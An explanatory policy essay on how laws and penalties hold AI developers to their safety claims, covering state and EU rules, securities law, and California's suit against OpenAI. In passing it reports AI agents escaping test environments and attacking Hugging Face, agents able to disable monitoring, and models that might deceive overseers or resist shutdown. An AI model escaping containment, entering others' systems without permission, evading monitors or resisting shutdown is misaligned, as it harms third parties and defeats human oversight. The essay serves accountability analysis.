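New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements and seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess developers, so New York should have specialist staff to examine their claims.

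Illinois's SB 315 takes up outside audits, an idea California dropped. The Gujarat pollution experiment showed that the value of an audit depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Two California bills from 2025 concerned AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have encouraged developers to submit to testing, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report their misconduct. A register could help readers identify an auditor with a poor record, but it would not stop an auditor from depending on one client.

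The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that falsely told customers it was following the Accord might still break ordinary laws against deception.

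### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for misleading information given in response to a formal request.

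The Act's Code of Practice gives more detail. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. For each of their most capable models, signatories must send a report to the EU's AI Office and have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Independent testing isn't required if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. The second exception could become a loophole, because qualified evaluators might turn down a developer that offers too little time or access.

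The Code comes close to requiring developers to correct their safety claims. A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. It must date the update, give it a version number and explain in a changelog what changed and why. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A developer could therefore correct its report to the regulator while customers still read the old claim.

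### General laws against deception

Companies must also obey laws against misleading customers, whether or not their products use AI. The Federal Trade Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules cover the company's own statements, and the FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the rules apply when other people praise its products.

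In 2025, the Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. Under the settlement, Workado had to email customers about the case and stop making accuracy claims without evidence. The email is a useful precedent for correcting a system card because it reached people who might have relied on the false number. However, the Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

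States have their own laws. California's Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts each misleading brochure separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

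Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if a company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove intent to deceive. A company can also be liable if a false statement elsewhere, such as in a system card, misleads investors, but they must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. Liability for such statements extends to private companies, including OpenAI, because it covers their shares too. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that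 could break records* (2026) reported that OpenAI's plans to list were on hold and that Sam Altman had called a listing this year "ill-advised" because of AI safety concerns.

Investors and the public do not always need the same information. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was accelerating. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want to know that immediately. An investor might have seen faster research as good news and, without METR's finding, might have paid too little for the shares. METR published the finding two weeks before the listing, so investors could take it into account.

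Securities law also gives companies a reason to list dangers, since investors who lose money have a harder time arguing that the company hid a risk described in its prospectus. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported that Anthropic's risk section ran to about 94 pages. The company warned that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* quoted a further warning that models might "resist shutdown". These warnings may well be sincere, but even a company with no special concern for safety would have a legal reason to include them. The wording still has to be accurate, and American courts have allowed lawsuits against companies that described something as a possibility after it had already happened.

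Employees' incentives also changed with the listing. According to The Tech Portal, non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, but most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days, until about 18 May 2027, to sell the rest. An employee who discovers a serious error in April has a reason to hope the company will not announce it before she can sell. Insider-trading law would forbid her to sell while she knew about the error and the public did not, but it would not require her to report it to a colleague.

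### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving overseers or sabotaging safety research.

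OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove its claim about autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the field at completing long tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

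The complaint was mainly about conduct. OpenAI would have made a false safety claim only if it had also misled people about whether it was following the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to comply. So if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not might excuse its statements about compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

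The complaint also shows that much depends on how a developer words its promises, because it can write a vague one and decide what it means when a product is ready. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing the change to its framework before releasing the model. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February.

### California's suit against OpenAI

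On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state makes two main accusations under the Unfair Competition Law: that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The nuisance claim is about OpenAI's conduct, and alleges that unsafe testing endangered the public and that the potential harm outweighed the social value.

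The state says that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. If OpenAI promised constant oversight when nobody was watching the relevant agents, that would be strong evidence for the state. A general statement that it took security seriously would be much weaker evidence, since a company can take security seriously and still make mistakes.

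According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but as IBTimes UK pointed out, these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit seemed to target OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on its misaligned models and strengthened its safeguards. His response answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim. If other developers have trouble containing their models, the problem may be hard to solve, but that does not make OpenAI's earlier assurances true.

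OpenAI might also argue that its statements about internal testing did not influence customers, because someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters may never have read about the company's test environments. Business customers might care more, because a developer that cannot contain its models could put their data at risk. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI made misleading statements to consumers and the public.

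California may have preferred its older Unfair Competition Law because the attack fell far short of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That law covers ordinary deception and does not require proof of intent. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits the company made through the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the claims when the November reports appeared.

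Allegations of false safety claims are more central to other states' cases. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the grounds and reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" to use a product that encouraged self-harm and violence. A safety claim about a product people used may be easier to connect to their decisions than one about a research environment. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over its chatbot, according to the Associated Press.

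Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic also faces a lawsuit from a coalition of advocacy groups, which accuses it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. As he describes it, the accusation is about what the companies built, not what they said about it.

### When a false claim pays

A simple model from the economics of crime helps to compare these penalties. For a company that cares only about money, a false claim pays when

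G > p × F

where *G* is the gain from the claim, *p* is the chance that someone detects it and the company is punished, and *F* is the penalty.

This example uses Anthropic's finances for realistic figures and does not imply that the company has lied. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal, or about $184 million a day. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue. If a false claim let a company of this size release a model a week early, and that raised the week's revenue by 1%, the company would gain about $12.9 million before costs.

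The table uses that gain. The week and the 1% are invented, and the other figures are calculated from published numbers. The last column gives the chance of punishment at which the expected penalty equals the gain.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certain punishment is too little |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | Even certain punishment is too little |
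| EU maximum in 2026 (3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion) | $138 million | 9% |
| State penalty as large as Johnson & Johnson's | $302 million | 4% |
| EU maximum in 2027 (3% of revenue for January to September 2026 alone) | $997 million | 1.3% |
| Compensation if shares fell 5% below the offer price | $4.07 billion | 0.3% |

In the two EU rows, the maximum fine depends on the company's turnover in the previous year. For a company that is growing very fast, that maximum may be small compared with what it earns by the time it makes the false claim.

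If the false claim avoided a three-month delay that would have cost a fifth of the quarter's revenue, the developer would gain about $3.4 billion, more than even the 2027 EU maximum penalty. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, and a court would make investors prove that the false claim caused their losses. But a developer could commit many violations at once, and it would probably lose customers.

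Compensation equal to the gain doesn't remove the incentive to make a false claim. If a false claim had raised the offer price by 1%, Anthropic would have collected an extra $813 million. If it had to repay exactly that amount when caught, it would still profit on average unless detection were certain. A penalty has to exceed the gain to make up for undetected cases.

The model is less convincing as an account of how people behave, because it treats a company as a single person doing a calculation. Many employees would refuse to publish a figure they knew was false, and none of the corrected AI claims described earlier has turned out to be a deliberate lie. For honest companies, the more relevant decision is how much to spend on checking their claims.

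Suppose that reading all the answers in a safety test costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of publishing a wrong figure from 10% to 1%. If a company faces a 5% chance of a $1 million fine for each wrong figure it publishes, the extra check saves it only $4,500 in expected fines (0.09 × 0.05 × $1 million). The company would need another reason to pay for the check, such as its reputation or its staff's professional standards.

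### How a drug company's incentives differ

The FDA's power to block sales affects both sides of the inequality, because a drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the agency has checked its evidence. Under SB 53, a large developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model and start earning money before anyone outside the company has checked the report.

AI regulators have much less of the underlying data than drug regulators do. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Either way, the attorney general had to ask for the evidence after the harm, whereas a drug company must hand over its trial data before it can sell a drug. The European Commission can demand information and test a model, so it is closer to the FDA, but it does not approve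 models in advance.

AI models are also replaced faster than drugs. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years, so even a late correction could affect many prescriptions. Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about ten months. If a developer delays a correction for that long, most customers may have moved to a newer model and no longer care. The error can still matter if the developer used the same faulty test on the newer model.

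Harm from medicine can be as hard to see as harm from AI. It took large trials to show that Vioxx was causing heart attacks, whereas the attack on Hugging Face left computer records and the victim noticed it. But a model that helps someone design a weapon may leave no public trace, and a claim that safeguards will prevent a catastrophe can look correct for years because nobody has tried hard enough to defeat them.

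Admitting an error is expensive in both industries. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it lost a major source of income, and it later paid billions of dollars in settlements. An AI developer can often repair a model or add safeguards without taking it off the market, so admitting an error should cost it less. However, if the error affects the methods it uses for every model, the admission may cast doubt on all its products. A listed company's shares may also fall the same day.

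### Whether the medical comparison holds

Drug companies usually want their products to look safe, but an AI developer may also gain by exaggerating a danger. A frightening model sounds powerful, which can attract investors and customers. A developer might also hope that alarming claims will lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. People who argue for borrowing medicine's rules assume that companies want their products to look safe, so their argument doesn't account for these incentives.

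This weakens the comparison with medicine less than it seems to, because companies there sometimes exaggerate how common or serious a disease is to sell the treatment. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an exaggerated warning could violate it just as a false reassurance could. An evaluator should disclose who would gain from a high danger rating and who would gain from a low one, and should publish enough of the evidence for readers to check whether the rating is too high or too low.

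The comparison is weaker on measurement. Doctors largely agree on what counts as a heart attack, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model could escape human control. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project concerned "long-range autonomy", which the company admitted it could not measure definitively. A regulator relying on a poor test might fine the developer of a safe model and miss a dangerous one.

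Medicine sometimes relies on imperfect measures too. Antidepressant trials use questionnaires, for example, but the company must still register its main outcome in advance. An AI developer could likewise publish the test, the passing score and the scoring rule before testing a model, although it could choose an easy test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly said that SB 53 lets companies adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

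The most practical objection to tougher penalties is that they may discourage candid reporting. California's suit gives developers some reason to worry. According to the Associated Press, Bonta used OpenAI's own report that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. The state would reply that it also sued because OpenAI was withholding information, and it says in the complaint that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

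In the incentive model, a heavier penalty can encourage or discourage correction, depending on whether it also applies to developers who report their own errors. Suppose a developer finds an error that would cost it $5 million in lost sales to correct. If it stays silent, it has an 8% chance of being caught and paying $50 million, so silence costs $4 million on average, less than correction. Doubling the penalty to $100 million raises the average cost of silence to $8 million, which makes correction cheaper. But if the developer would also have to pay the $100 million after reporting the error itself, correction would cost $105 million, and the heavier penalty would encourage silence.

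Penalties should therefore be high for concealment and low or zero for prompt correction. American aviation has used a version of this approach for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential safety programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the incident involved a crime or an accident.

SB 53 gives developers some protection by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. That may make them more candid with officials, but it keeps the public from reading the reports. When a safety claim is wrong, the public needs to see the correction. It would be better to waive the fine if the developer publishes a dated notice within, say, 14 days of confirming the error and gives the regulator the evidence. The waiver should not protect a developer that made the claim knowing it was false, or prevent people the developer harmed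 from suing.
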